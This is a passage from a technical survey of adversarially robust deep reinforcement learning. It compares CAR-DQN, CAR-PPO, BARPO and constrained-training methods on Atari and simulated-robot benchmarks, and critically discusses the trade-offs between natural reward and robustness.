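They proved this with a simple environment. The state s is a number between −1 and 1, and the agent can step left or right. Stepping right earns s and stepping left earns −s, so right is best above zero and left is best below it. They then took the correct Q-values and cut narrow, deep dips into the value of the best action at regular intervals. The resulting policy is wrong only inside the dips, but if the dips are closer together than the attack budget, an attacker can always show the agent an observation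 that falls in one.

The table shows this calculation for γ = 0.99 and a budget of 0.01, with 101 dips on each side of zero. It compares the dips with Q-values that are off by at most 0.01 everywhere.

| | Narrow dips | Error of at most 0.01 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 101 | 0.01 |
| Total error for each action, added up over the interval | 0.01 | at most 0.02 |
| Share of states with a wrong action, no attack | 0.01% | at most 1% |
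| Share of states where an attacker can cause a wrong action | 100% | at most 2% |

The Q-values with dips could look better in ordinary testing because they are almost never wrong on clean states, but an attacker can exploit them in every state. When the largest error is small, the two actions can swap rank only near zero, where their true values are almost equal.

The same result holds for every measure of error that averages over states, including the squared error, however small the average is. Only a small maximum error (the L^∞ norm) rules out the dips. This is an existence proof, so it doesn't show that DQN training produces such dips, but it fits the experiments, in which DQN agents play well on clean frames and fail completely when each pixel changes by one grey level.

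Because Q* is unknown, training minimizes the Bellman error, the difference between a Q-value and its target, instead of the distance to Q*. Li and colleagues proved that a small maximum Bellman error guarantees a small maximum distance from Q*, but a small average Bellman error does not. The distance can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the maximum Bellman error, so at γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 requires a Bellman error of at most 0.0001 in every state.

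### The CAR loss

No program can check every state, so CAR-DQN approximates the maximum with the moves in a training batch. For stored move i, in which the agent took action aᵢ in state sᵢ, received rᵢ and reached s′ᵢ, the training step works as follows:

1. Compute the usual target on clean frames, yᵢ = rᵢ + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′ᵢ, a′), using the delayed copy of the network.
2. Find the worst error within the budget, eᵢ = max over s̃ in B(sᵢ) of | yᵢ − Q(s̃, aᵢ) |.
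3. Give the move a weight αᵢ = exp(eᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ/λ), and add up αᵢ · eᵢ over the batch.

The inner maximisation in step 2 has two versions. The PGD version searches for a perturbed frame with a large error. The other version uses IBP to compute a lower limit l and an upper limit u on Q(s̃, aᵢ), and replaces the error with the larger of |yᵢ − l| and |yᵢ − u|. For example, if the target is 2.0 and the limits are 1.6 and 2.7, the IBP version uses 0.7 as the error.

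The parameter λ controls how much weight the largest errors get. Suppose three moves have errors of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. With λ = 1, their weights are about 0.22, 0.30 and 0.49, and the loss is 0.68. As λ approaches 0, only the largest error counts and the loss approaches 1.0. With a very large λ, all three count almost equally and the loss is about 0.57. Li and colleagues introduced these soft weights because using only the worst move wastes the rest of the batch.

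The CAR loss pulls the Q-value of the stored action towards its ordinary target on every frame within the perturbation budget, whereas the SA-DQN and RADIAL losses protect the action with the highest current Q-value. Because the clean frame is within the budget, a single loss covers both natural and robust performance, with no weight needed to balance them.

The theory behind CAR-DQN calls for the target at the perturbed frame s̃, but the game never continues from s̃, so CAR-DQN approximates it with the target from the clean frame. Li and colleagues proved that the difference is at most proportional to ε in smooth environments. They warn that if training pushes the loss below that difference, the true objective may start to rise, which could explain some of the instability they saw.

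### Atari results by solver

Li and colleagues trained CAR-DQN the same way Oikarinen and colleagues had trained RADIAL, starting from the released plain DQN agents and training for another 4.5 million steps. Each pair in the table gives the natural reward and then the reward under ten-step PGD at 1/255, averaged over 50 episodes.

| Solver | Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
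| None | DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 | 33.9 / 0.0 | 1,317 / 22 | 41,492 / 0 |
| PGD | SA-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.6 / 23.4 | 1,249 / 966 | 33,380 / 20,482 |
| PGD | CAR-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 34.0 / 33.7 | 1,307 / 1,243 | 49,700 / 43,286 |
| Relaxation | SA-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 46,372 / 44,960 |
| Relaxation | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.1 / 33.3 | 1,342 / 1,342 | 46,224 / 45,990 |
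| Relaxation | WocaR-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.8 / 31.0 | 1,315 / 1,312 | 43,686 / 45,636 |
| Relaxation | CAR-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.2 / 33.2 | 1,350 / 1,348 | 49,398 / 49,456 |

The largest differences are among the agents trained with PGD. On RoadRunner, CAR-DQN earned more than twice as much reward under attack as SA-DQN, and its natural reward was almost 50% higher. On Freeway, the attack reduced CAR-DQN's reward by 0.3 points and SA-DQN's by 10. These results suggest that much of the weakness of PGD-trained agents in earlier tables came from the SA-DQN loss rather than the PGD solver.

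The comparison may favour CAR-DQN, which trained for 10.5 million steps in all, while the SA-DQN agents probably trained for 6 million. The 2025 extension describes the SA-DQN agents as officially released models, but also describes all the baselines as having trained for 4.5 million further steps from the released DQN agents. The SA-DQN scores on RoadRunner are very close to the 34,032 and 20,402 that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020, so these are probably the released agents. CAR-DQN's extra steps may also explain part of its lead over plain DQN on RoadRunner.

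The differences are much smaller between agents trained with relaxations. CAR-DQN beat RADIAL on RoadRunner by about 3,200 points without an attack and 3,500 under PGD, and the standard error of each average is about 1,000. Each lead is roughly twice the standard error of the difference, but the table reports only one agent per method, so it doesn't show how much the lead would vary between training runs. On BankHeist and Freeway, RADIAL and CAR-DQN score nearly the same.

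CAR-DQN took about 14 hours to train, two more than RADIAL and about half as long as SA-DQN on the same hardware.

### A high reward without certified actions

The PGD-trained CAR-DQN agents had an action certification rate of 0 in all four games, even in Freeway, where the attack barely lowered the reward. The relaxation-trained agents had rates of 0.986 in Pong, 0.981 in Freeway, 0.974 in BankHeist and 0.760 in RoadRunner.

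As with the PGD version of SA-DQN, training does not keep the IBP bounds narrow, so at every step they can fail to certify the action even when perturbations within the budget barely change the actual Q-values.

Attacks are then the only test of the agent's robustness. Li and colleagues tested the Atari agents with PGD and MinBest, neither of which optimizes over future steps. On RoadRunner, MinBest did less damage than PGD to the PGD-trained CAR-DQN agent, leaving it with a reward of 48,908. A stronger attack might still have found a weakness that PGD training had left.

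Even with relaxations, certification varies between agents trained by the same method. A CAR-DQN agent from the paper's ablation experiments had nearly the same RoadRunner reward as the agent in the main table, but its ACR was 0.947 compared with 0.760.

### What the ablations separate

To test the infinity-norm argument, Li and colleagues trained DQN agents with average error (L¹), squared error (L²) and the CAR loss (L^∞). Each pair of numbers shows natural reward and reward under PGD at 1/255.

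| Game | L¹ | L² | L^∞ (CAR loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 21.8 / 21.7 | 33.3 / 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 / 27 | 1,315 / 19 | 1,356 / 1,357 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 / 0 | 30,620 / 0 | 49,500 / 48,230 |

The L² agent in Freeway is an exception to the pattern. Its score did not fall under attack, but it was only about 22 in every test, which suggests a simple policy that depends little on the traffic.

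The ablation changes two things at once. The CAR loss gives more weight to the worst moves in a batch, and it also searches for the worst frame around each move, which the L¹ and L² losses don't do. Li and colleagues' experiments with λ help to separate these effects. With λ = ∞, every move in the batch counts equally, but each error is still the worst one within the budget. Under PGD, these agents kept rewards of 36,760 on RoadRunner, 1,316 on BankHeist and 30.9 on Freeway, while the L¹ agents kept almost nothing. Most of the robustness therefore comes from the search around each frame.

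The soft weights improved performance further. With λ = 1, the RoadRunner agent earned 49,500 without an attack, compared with 40,890 with equal weights. Using only the worst move (λ = 0) gave 25,160 and an ACR of 0.007 on RoadRunner, but worked almost as well in the other games. Performance on RoadRunner changed little for λ between 0.5 and 10.

### Budgets larger than the training budget

If one accepts the theory, CAR-DQN's guarantee covers only the budget used in training. In tests reported in the 2024 paper's appendix, the PGD-trained CAR-DQN agents lost much of their reward at the larger budgets of 3/255 and 5/255. On RoadRunner, PGD attacks lowered their reward to 25,740 at 3/255 and 2,574 at 5/255, and on Pong the agents lost every point at 5/255.

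The relaxation-trained agents did better. At 5/255, CAR-DQN won every point in Pong and scored at least 1,191 in BankHeist under both attacks, while RADIAL fell to 4.9 in Pong and 733 in BankHeist under MinBest. RADIAL was clearly ahead on RoadRunner, where it scored 42,162 under PGD at 3/255, compared with 28,588 for CAR-DQN.

Li and colleagues attribute RADIAL's lead to its stricter loss. Its loose bounds and the margin it requires between actions push the Q-values further apart than is necessary for robustness within the training budget. This improves robustness to larger perturbations but can reduce natural reward. To compare the methods at matching budgets, they retrained both on RoadRunner with larger budgets. The table gives the lower of the rewards under PGD and MinBest.

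| Agent and training budget | Natural reward | Attacked at 3/255 | Attacked at 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN, 1/255 | 46,224 | 42,036 | 23,248 |
| CAR-DQN, 1/255 | 49,398 | 28,588 | 15,592 |
| RADIAL-DQN, 3/255 | 34,656 | 34,374 | 27,926 |
| CAR-DQN, 3/255 | 47,348 | 42,602 | 24,862 |
| RADIAL-DQN, 5/255 | 35,160 | 36,732 | 34,592 |
| CAR-DQN, 5/255 | 42,545 | 37,535 | 38,150 |

When both methods trained at the test budget, CAR-DQN scored higher than RADIAL with and without an attack. But the RADIAL agent trained at 1/255 scored 42,036 under a 3/255 attack, practically the same as CAR-DQN trained at 3/255. Choosing RADIAL's training budget well therefore removes most of CAR-DQN's advantage at 3/255, though CAR-DQN stays ahead by about 3,600 points at 5/255.

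CAR-DQN's natural reward fell by 14% as the perturbation budget in training rose from 1/255 to 5/255. This could mean that robustness reduces reward, or that the same 4.5 million steps are too few for a harder problem. The ACR was 0 for every relaxation-trained CAR-DQN agent trained at 1/255 and tested at 3/255, so the rewards in these tests depend on the strength of the attack. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, PA-AD removed nearly all the reward of released RADIAL agents on RoadRunner at 3/255, so the scores above 40,000 in this table may be much too high.

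### How much the four games support the theory

During training, CAR-DQN's natural and PGD rewards rose together in all four games, across five random seeds. Li and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the ordinary optimal policy is also the robust one. One agent with a top score and no loss under attack would be enough to show that a game doesn't force a trade-off at that attack budget. But equal rewards alone are weak evidence, since an agent that ignores the screen earns the same reward with or without an attack.

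The natural reward therefore has to be close to the best an undefended agent can earn. In Pong it is the maximum. In Freeway, CAR-DQN with the PGD solver scored 34.0, level with plain DQN. The best achievable reward is unknown in BankHeist and RoadRunner, where a plain agent trained for longer, or given the usual four frames, might do better than any agent in the table.

The attack also has to be strong, but this is less of a concern at 1/255, because even PA-AD reduced the reward of the released RADIAL agents only slightly at that budget. High certification rates in three of the games also lessen the concern. RoadRunner is less certain, because the bounds did not certify 24% of the steps for the CAR-DQN agent in the main table.

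The results are thus fairly good evidence that robustness at one grey level reduces reward little or not at all in these four games. They don't test the consistency assumption, which concerns the unknown Q*, and they don't cover tasks where small changes to the observation call for different actions. The theory also concerns which policy is best, not whether training finds it. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, a later paper from the same group, reports a trade-off in practical policy-gradient training.

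### CAR-PPO on four robots

The 2025 extension applies the same idea to PPO. Li and colleagues show that a PPO update moves the policy towards a target policy, which gives more probability to actions with a higher advantage. The update reduces the average distance to that target over the states the agent visits. They prove that a policy can be arbitrarily close to the target on average and still have a harmful perturbation near every state. Limiting the largest distance, rather than the average, rules this out except near states where the target policy's two most likely actions have almost equal probability.

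For each stored action, CAR-PPO searches for the perturbed observation that makes PPO's clipped objective worst, then weights the actions softly as CAR-DQN does. It adds this loss to the ordinary PPO loss with a weight κ of 0.1, 0.3 or 1.0, so it again has to balance two losses.

The 2020 PPO penalty needed noisy SGLD steps because its gradient is zero at the clean observation. The CAR-PPO loss doesn't have this problem, since it depends on the probability of the action the agent took, which usually changes as soon as the observation does. Li and colleagues tried both PGD and SGLD, with ten steps each.

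The results for each method come from the agent with median performance among 17 trained. The attacks were random noise, the critic attack, MAD, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. Each pair of rewards gives the natural reward and the lowest reward across the six attacks.

| Agent | Hopper, 0.075 | Walker2d, 0.05 | HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Ant, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,622 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
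| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| CAR-PPO (SGLD) | 3,566 / 1,990 | 4,622 / 3,134 | 4,599 / 3,888 | 5,056 / 3,088 |
| CAR-PPO (PGD) | 3,711 / 1,652 | 4,755 / 4,303 | 5,053 / 4,860 | 5,029 / 3,099 |

CAR-PPO had the highest worst-case reward on every robot. With the PGD solver, it matched or beat plain PPO's natural reward on three robots and fell 7% below it on Ant. It kept over 90% of its natural reward under attack on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, 62% on Ant and 45% on Hopper.

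These results provide little evidence for or against the theorem, which covers agents with a finite set of actions. A robot's best torque usually changes slightly whenever its position or velocity does, so almost any perturbation changes the best action and the consistency assumption fails almost everywhere. The smoothness argument may still apply, because a slightly wrong torque often reduces reward only a little.

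The claim that CAR-PPO loses no natural reward also depends on the plain agent used for comparison. Plain PPO scored 5,048 on HalfCheetah here, but 7,117 in the experiments by Liang and colleagues. Their WocaR agent scored 6,032 in natural reward and 4,269 in the worst case, compared with 5,053 and 4,860 for CAR-PPO. On Ant, their WocaR agent did slightly better than CAR-PPO on both measures. The groups trained different networks against different sets of attackers, so these numbers don't show which method is better.

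CAR-PPO was also more sensitive to λ than CAR-DQN. On Walker2d with the PGD solver, the worst-case reward was 1,098 with λ = 10, 4,303 with λ = 100 and 1,362 with λ = 1,000. Natural reward was more than 1,300 points lower with λ = 10 and λ = 1,000 than with λ = 100. Seven of the eight CAR-PPO results in the table have the highest worst-case reward among the three values of λ that Li and colleagues tried for that robot and solver.

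## December 2025 to 2026: the trade-off in policy-gradient training

If no allowed perturbation changes the best action, the same policy is best with and without an attack. Yet many robust PPO agents earn less than ordinary ones when nobody attacks them. In December 2025, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, from the group behind CAR-DQN, proposed that this happens because standard and adversarial training can get stuck at different suboptimal policies, even when both have the same best policy.

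### Where training stops

Standard training looks for the policy with the highest reward. Adversarial training, as Li and colleagues define it, looks for the policy with the highest reward against its own strongest adversary:

standard: max over π of V(π)

adversarial: max over π of [ min over ν of V(π ∘ ν) ]

V is the expected discounted reward, and π ∘ ν is the policy π acting on the observations that the adversary ν shows it. Li and colleagues use the ISA-MDP from their earlier work, in which both problems have the same solution.

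PPO estimates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's weights raises the reward fastest, and takes a small step that way. Progress stops where the gradient is zero. A first-order stationary policy is a policy at such a point, provided that the reward doesn't curve upwards in any direction there. PPO doesn't compare all possible policies, so it can stop at a stationary policy even when another policy would earn a higher reward.

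Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training approaches a stationary policy of this kind. Their upper bound on the average squared gradient has two terms. The first is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of updates, so four times as many updates halve it. The second depends on how far the training adversary is from the strongest one, and more updates don't reduce it. The proof assumes that the attacker's problem in each state is strongly convex, so it has a single worst perturbation that gradient steps can find. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this assumption. Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee that the final policy is good.

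### A two-state trap

Li and colleagues built an environment with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9 to show how an adversary can create a poor stopping point.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance that the next state is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −0.45 | 30% |
| 1 | B | −0.10 | 1% |
| 2 | A | 0.50 | 80% |
| 2 | B | 0.50 | 1% |

State 2 gives a high reward, and action A is the way to reach it and stay there. The adversary can make either state look like the other. The best policy always chooses A whatever it observes, so attacks don't reduce its reward. Its value, averaged over the two starting states, is 1.03. Always choosing B is also immune to attack, but its value is −0.65.

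Without an adversary, an agent that always chooses B can first learn to choose A in state 2, which raises its value to 0.22, and then learn to choose A in state 1, which raises it to 1.03. With an adversary, the agent can't get past the first step. Once it favours A when it sees state 2 and B when it sees state 1, the adversary swaps the two observations. The agent then incurs an extra penalty in state 1 and leaves state 2 almost immediately, which gives its policy a value of −2.09, the lowest of any policy.

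The agent could instead make A more likely in both states at once, which gives the adversary nothing to exploit. But the value falls before it rises:

| Probability of A in both states | 0 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, with or without an attack | −0.65 | −0.94 | −0.65 | −0.12 | 1.03 |

Small uphill steps can't cross this dip, so adversarial training leaves the agent at "always B". In a simple environment of this kind, Li and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies ended at the poor solution. The example proves that such traps can exist, but only experiments can show whether they matter in larger tasks.

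### BARPO: an adversary that ignores the reward

Li and colleagues propose BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation) as a remedy. The agent still learns to earn reward under perturbed observations, but instead of lowering the reward, the training adversary looks for the observation that shifts the agent's action probabilities most, measured by the KL divergence. Many such shifts do little harm, so this adversary is weaker and should create fewer traps.

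The PPO version works as follows:

1. The agent plays on clean observations, and the program estimates the advantage of each action.
2. For each stored state, ten SGLD steps search the budget for the observation that changes the action probabilities most.
3. The program computes PPO's clipped loss with the probability that the stored action has on that perturbed observation.
4. It adds κ times this loss to the ordinary PPO loss and updates the policy.

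SA-PPO uses the same search but penalises the shift itself. BARPO penalises a shift only through its effect on the PPO loss, so it does not penalise making a bad action less likely.

A theorem in the paper proves that when an attacker uses gradient steps to find perturbations that lower the reward, the lost reward is at least proportional to the KL divergence the perturbations cause, as long as that divergence is small. The theorem doesn't prove that BARPO's adversary does much damage, because that adversary targets the KL divergence instead of the reward.

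### Results on the robots

Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and reported the one with median performance. They chose that agent using random noise, the critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa, then ran the two computationally intensive learned attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD, only on that agent. Each pair gives the natural reward and the lowest reward across the six attacks. "Ordinary loss" means the PPO loss on clean observations.

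| Robot and budget | Standard PPO | Adversarial training | Adversarial training plus ordinary loss | BARPO without ordinary loss | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,675 / 1,037 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,997 / about 1,090 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
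| Ant, 0.15 | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | about 5,390 / 1,185 | 3,647 / 2,659 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Adversarial training alone cut natural reward by 32% on Hopper and by more than half on the other robots. BARPO without the ordinary loss earned more than adversarial training alone on all four robots, both with and without an attack. On Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, it earned more under its worst attack than the adversarially trained agent earned with no attack.

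The adversary in these experiments only roughly approximates the strongest one in the theory. It uses ten PGD steps to minimize PPO's clipped objective for each stored action, so it attacks each time step separately, without planning ahead.

Adding the ordinary loss to adversarial training restored most of the natural reward but didn't reliably improve robustness. On HalfCheetah, natural reward rose from 1,412 to 4,997 while the lowest reward under attack barely changed, and on Ant the reward under attack fell.

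The full BARPO method also had a higher worst-case reward than SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR on all four robots, beating the best of them by 4% to 154%. But the main comparison leaves out CAR-PPO, the group's own method from February 2025. Both papers report the same results for the older defences, so the agents are probably the same too. With the PGD solver, CAR-PPO had higher natural and worst-case rewards than BARPO on every robot. On HalfCheetah, its worst-case reward was 4,860, compared with 3,181 for BARPO.

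That comparison weakens the case against strong training adversaries. CAR-PPO's adversary also makes the clipped objective as bad as possible, and the method differs from adversarial training with the ordinary loss mainly by giving extra weight to the worst-hit actions. Training against a strong adversary therefore doesn't always produce a poor policy, although CAR-PPO depended heavily on the setting that controls those weights.

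On Humanoid, the most complex robot, adversarial training alone reached a natural reward of only 551, compared with 5,227 for standard PPO. BARPO reached 6,615 and kept at least 6,031 under four attacks, slightly ahead of SA-PPO's 6,315 and 5,889. The four attacks didn't include SA-RL or PA-AD.

### Relative loss favours agents with little to lose

Li and colleagues measure robustness by the share of reward that an agent loses:

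relative loss = (natural reward − lowest attacked reward) / natural reward

On Ant, adversarial training is far ahead by this measure. Its agent lost 61 of 1,709 points, or less than 4%, while the BARPO agent lost 44%. But the BARPO agent earned 2,825 under its worst attack, more than the adversarially trained agent earned without one, so BARPO is the better choice however often an attacker appears. SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR also earned more under their worst attacks than the adversarially trained agent, which earned 1,648.

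An agent with a low natural reward has little reward to lose under attack. The Ant task gives a bonus of 1 for every step in which the robot stays upright, so a robot that stands still for a full episode collects about 1,000, and small changes to its observations may hardly affect it.

Relative loss can rank an agent lower even when it earns more both with and without an attack. On Hopper, BARPO earned 3,684 without an attack and 1,340 under the worst one, while SA-PPO earned 3,518 and 1,286. BARPO's relative loss is still slightly larger, at 63.6% against 63.4%. The percentage also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, so adding the same bonus to every episode would make all the agents look more robust without changing how they move.

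### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Researchers usually choose κ by trying several values and keep it fixed throughout training. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues proposed letting the program adjust it, in a family of methods called RaC (robustness as a constraint). They treat robust training as a search for the highest natural reward among policies that don't lose too much to an attack:

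maximise J(π), subject to J(π) − J_attacked(π) ≤ tolerance × |J(π_k)|

J is the expected discounted reward and π_k is the policy before the update. A tolerance of 20% allows an attack to reduce the reward by up to a fifth.

A standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the constraint into a penalty with a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. Here the multiplier plays the role of κ, and the program updates it after collecting each batch of play:

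κ ← max( 0, κ + step size × (C − allowed loss) )

C is an upper bound on the reward an attack could remove. Suppose J is 300 and the tolerance is 20%, so the allowed loss is 60. If C is 90 and the step size is 0.001, κ rises by 0.001 × (90 − 60) = 0.03. If C later drops to 40, κ falls by 0.02. Fixed-weight training is the special case in which κ stays constant.

RaC-SA constrains the corrected version of the 2020 bound on lost reward, RaC-Radial constrains a bound that contains the RADIAL loss, and RaC-Mono requires that the worst-case reward not fall from one update to the next. Because the constants in these bounds are so large, the program rescales the robustness gradient to the same length as the reward gradient before applying κ.

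The constants still affect the updates to κ itself. In RaC-SA, C is 2 · max|R| / (1 − γ)² times the average shift in the action probabilities. The discounted reward can't exceed max|R| / (1 − γ), so the constraint can hold only if the average shift is at most

tolerance × (1 − γ) / 2

At γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 20%, that is 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. Few useful policies are likely to be that steady, so κ may spend much of training rising towards its cap. Andam and colleagues tried caps between 0.05 and 1, so the cap could in effect replace the old hand-picked weight. The results did vary with the tolerance, which suggests that κ was not always at its cap, but variation between training runs could produce the same pattern.

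### How the constrained agents did

Andam and colleagues tested the methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, training every agent for 2 million steps. They chose the agents to report in three stages:

1. From a search over training settings, they kept agents with a high natural reward.
2. They ran 40 Robust Sarsa attackers against these and discarded the agents that did poorly.
3. They ran the full set of attackers against the rest and reported the agent that did best under attack.

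The full set had 2,328 attackers for each agent: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 from SA-RL and 432 from Robust Sarsa. Running it once took about 1,382 processor-hours. Andam and colleagues give another reason for using so many attackers in a companion paper, where the settings that did the most damage to one defence were often ineffective against another.

Each pair gives the natural reward and the lowest reward across the three families of attack. The fixed-weight agent uses the SA-PPO penalty.

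| Robot | Fixed weight | RaC-SA | RaC-Radial | RaC-Mono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 / 3,796 | 4,983 / 4,802 | 5,903 / 3,728 | 5,335 / 4,670 |
| Hopper | 3,555 / 1,129 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 2,782 / 1,157 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 / 401 | 5,763 / 3,866 | 5,585 / 4,644 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

A constrained method had the highest worst-case reward on every robot, though which one varied. On Walker2d, RaC-SA earned 6% less natural reward than the fixed-weight agent but almost ten times as much reward under attack. On Hopper, it earned 36% less natural reward and was no more robust. RaC-Mono did poorly on Walker2d, where WocaR with a fixed-weight penalty had kept a reward of 4,444.

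The final agents often broke the constraint. On Hopper, the RaC-Radial agent was trained with a tolerance of 20% but lost 43% of its reward to the strongest attack. On Walker2d, the RaC-SA agent was trained with a tolerance of 10% but lost 33%. The tolerance also needed tuning. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial earned a reward of 4,680 under the Robust Sarsa attack with a tolerance of 20%, but only 888 with 10%.

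The gains can't all be credited to the learned weight. The fixed-weight agents trained with a budget that grew gradually, while the RaC agents faced the full budget from the start. Reporting the best agent under attack also gives higher numbers than reporting the median agent, as Li and colleagues did. The comparison has no undefended PPO agent, so it doesn't show how much any of these methods reduces natural reward.

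### Keeping the task solvable

BARPO gives its adversary the same aim in every state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) instead limits the adversary according to how much is at stake in each state. In its motivating example, an agent in open country can recover from heavy interference, but the same interference on a narrow bridge may make crossing impossible, no matter how long the agent trains.

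The proposed limit applies to every state s and action a:

Q_attacked(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α · [ Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ]

Each Q-value assumes an agent that has adapted as well as possible to the attack in question, the worst attack, or no attack. If an action is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, then α = 0.3 allows only attacks under which the agent can still earn at least 44.

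A lower α also makes the agent more cautious. The agent switches to a safer action roughly when the gain in worst-case value exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in clean value. This factor is about 0.43 for α = 0.3 and 4 for α = 0.8. In a small grid with dangerous cells, where the adversary interfered with the agent's movements instead of its observations, a policy computed against the unrestricted worst case avoided the path to the goal, while a policy with α = 0.3 reached the goal.

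For neural networks, a learned critic estimates the reward still achievable at each perturbation size, and the training attack uses a size that should respect the limit. With intermediate values of α, agents trained this way kept their natural performance, withstood a wide range of perturbation sizes, and did better than agents trained with fixed or randomly chosen sizes. But the limit applies only to the training attack, so an attacker at test time can still use the full budget on the bridge.

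### Estimating attacked reward from clean play

ATLA learns about long-term damage by playing extra episodes against an attacker, and WocaR does so with an extra network. Adversarial importance sampling (Advis), which Andam and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs neither because it reuses episodes the agent has already played without an attack.

Importance sampling estimates how one policy would do from episodes played by another, by giving more weight to the episodes that the new policy would be more likely to produce. Advis treats the attacked agent as the new policy:

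weight of an episode = product over its steps of [ worst-case probability of the action / original probability ]

The worst-case probabilities are the ones RADIAL's PPO version takes from certified output bounds. Multiplying each episode's reward by its weight and averaging the results gives an estimate of the reward under attack. Because the weights multiply from step to step, the estimate reflects the combined effect of many perturbations.

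Multiplication also makes the estimate unstable. If the worst-case probability of each action is 90% of the original, an episode's weight is 0.35 after 10 steps and about 0.00003 after 100. Andam and colleagues therefore raise the budget gradually, compute the estimate over short windows of play, and use lower-variance versions of importance sampling. The short windows limit how far ahead the method can account for damage.

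They tried three training objectives: raising the estimated reward under attack, shrinking the squared difference between clean and attacked reward, and penalising only a drop under attack. An agent can shrink the difference, or improve its relative loss of reward, by earning less in ordinary play, so the last two objectives rely on the ordinary PPO loss to protect natural reward. In their experiments on simulated robots, Advis had the strongest worst-case performance against an equally large set of learned attackers.

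### Three reasons why natural reward falls

A robust agent may earn less reward when it is not under attack because the task forces a trade-off between natural reward and robustness, because the penalty weight is too high, or because training stopped at a poor policy. The lower score alone can't distinguish these causes, but different experiments can.

If a task itself forces a trade-off between natural reward and robustness, no training method can remove it. In a tiny environment, researchers can check for such a trade-off by computing the best policies exactly, as in the three-state example of 2020. They can't do this for robot tasks, but one good agent is enough to rule out a trade-off up to the rewards it reaches. CAR-PPO does so on HalfCheetah, where it matched its group's plain PPO agent and lost little reward under attack. A trade-off at higher rewards remains possible, because another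 group's plain PPO agent earned about 2,000 points more and no robust agent has come close to that reward under attack. Poor results prove less, because they could reflect a limit of the task or of the training methods. On Hopper, for example, no agent in these comparisons has kept more than about 2,400 under its worst attack.

The effect of the penalty weight shows up when researchers change κ and leave everything else alone. Li and colleagues did this for BARPO:

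| Robot | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.3 | κ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,151 / 959 | 3,684 / 1,340 | 3,636 / 1,083 |
| Walker2d | 4,672 / 1,615 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,401 / 3,254 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,133 / 749 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 3,843 / 3,436 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 439 | 5,557 / 1,413 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

On HalfCheetah, lowering κ from 1.0 to 0.3 raised natural reward by 26% and lowered attacked reward by only 7%, so most of the loss in natural reward at κ = 1.0 was unnecessary. On Ant, the same change raised natural reward by 11% but halved the attacked reward. On Hopper, natural reward was 30% below that of standard PPO even with the smallest weight, so the cause was probably a bad training run or a poor stopping point rather than the weight.

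Adversarial training stopped at a poor policy on all four robots. With the same task and budget, BARPO without the ordinary loss found agents that earned more both with and without an attack, so a higher reward was possible. Neither method has a penalty weight that could explain the difference. On HalfCheetah, adversarial training ended with an attacked reward of 1,079 while BARPO reached 3,337, even though attacked reward is the objective of adversarial training.

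Two explanations remain for why adversarial training did so badly. It may have been caught in a trap like the one in the two-state example, or its one-step adversary may have been a poor stand-in for the attackers used in testing. Starting adversarial training from a finished BARPO agent would help distinguish them. If the agent kept its rewards, the good policy would be a stable stopping point that training from scratch fails to reach. If its rewards fell, the training objective itself would be pushing the agent away from good policies.

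## 2026: shared test libraries and whether published tables can be compared

Whether robustness appears to lower reward often depends on a difference of a few per cent between two published averages. Most of those averages come from groups that trained and tested agents with their own code. Following a single agent through several papers shows how much this matters. In 2026, three groups also released libraries that run the same tests on many agents.

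### One agent in three papers

The agent is the SA-DQN trained with a convex relaxation to play RoadRunner at a budget of 1/255. The last column gives the natural reward of the undefended DQN agent in the same paper.

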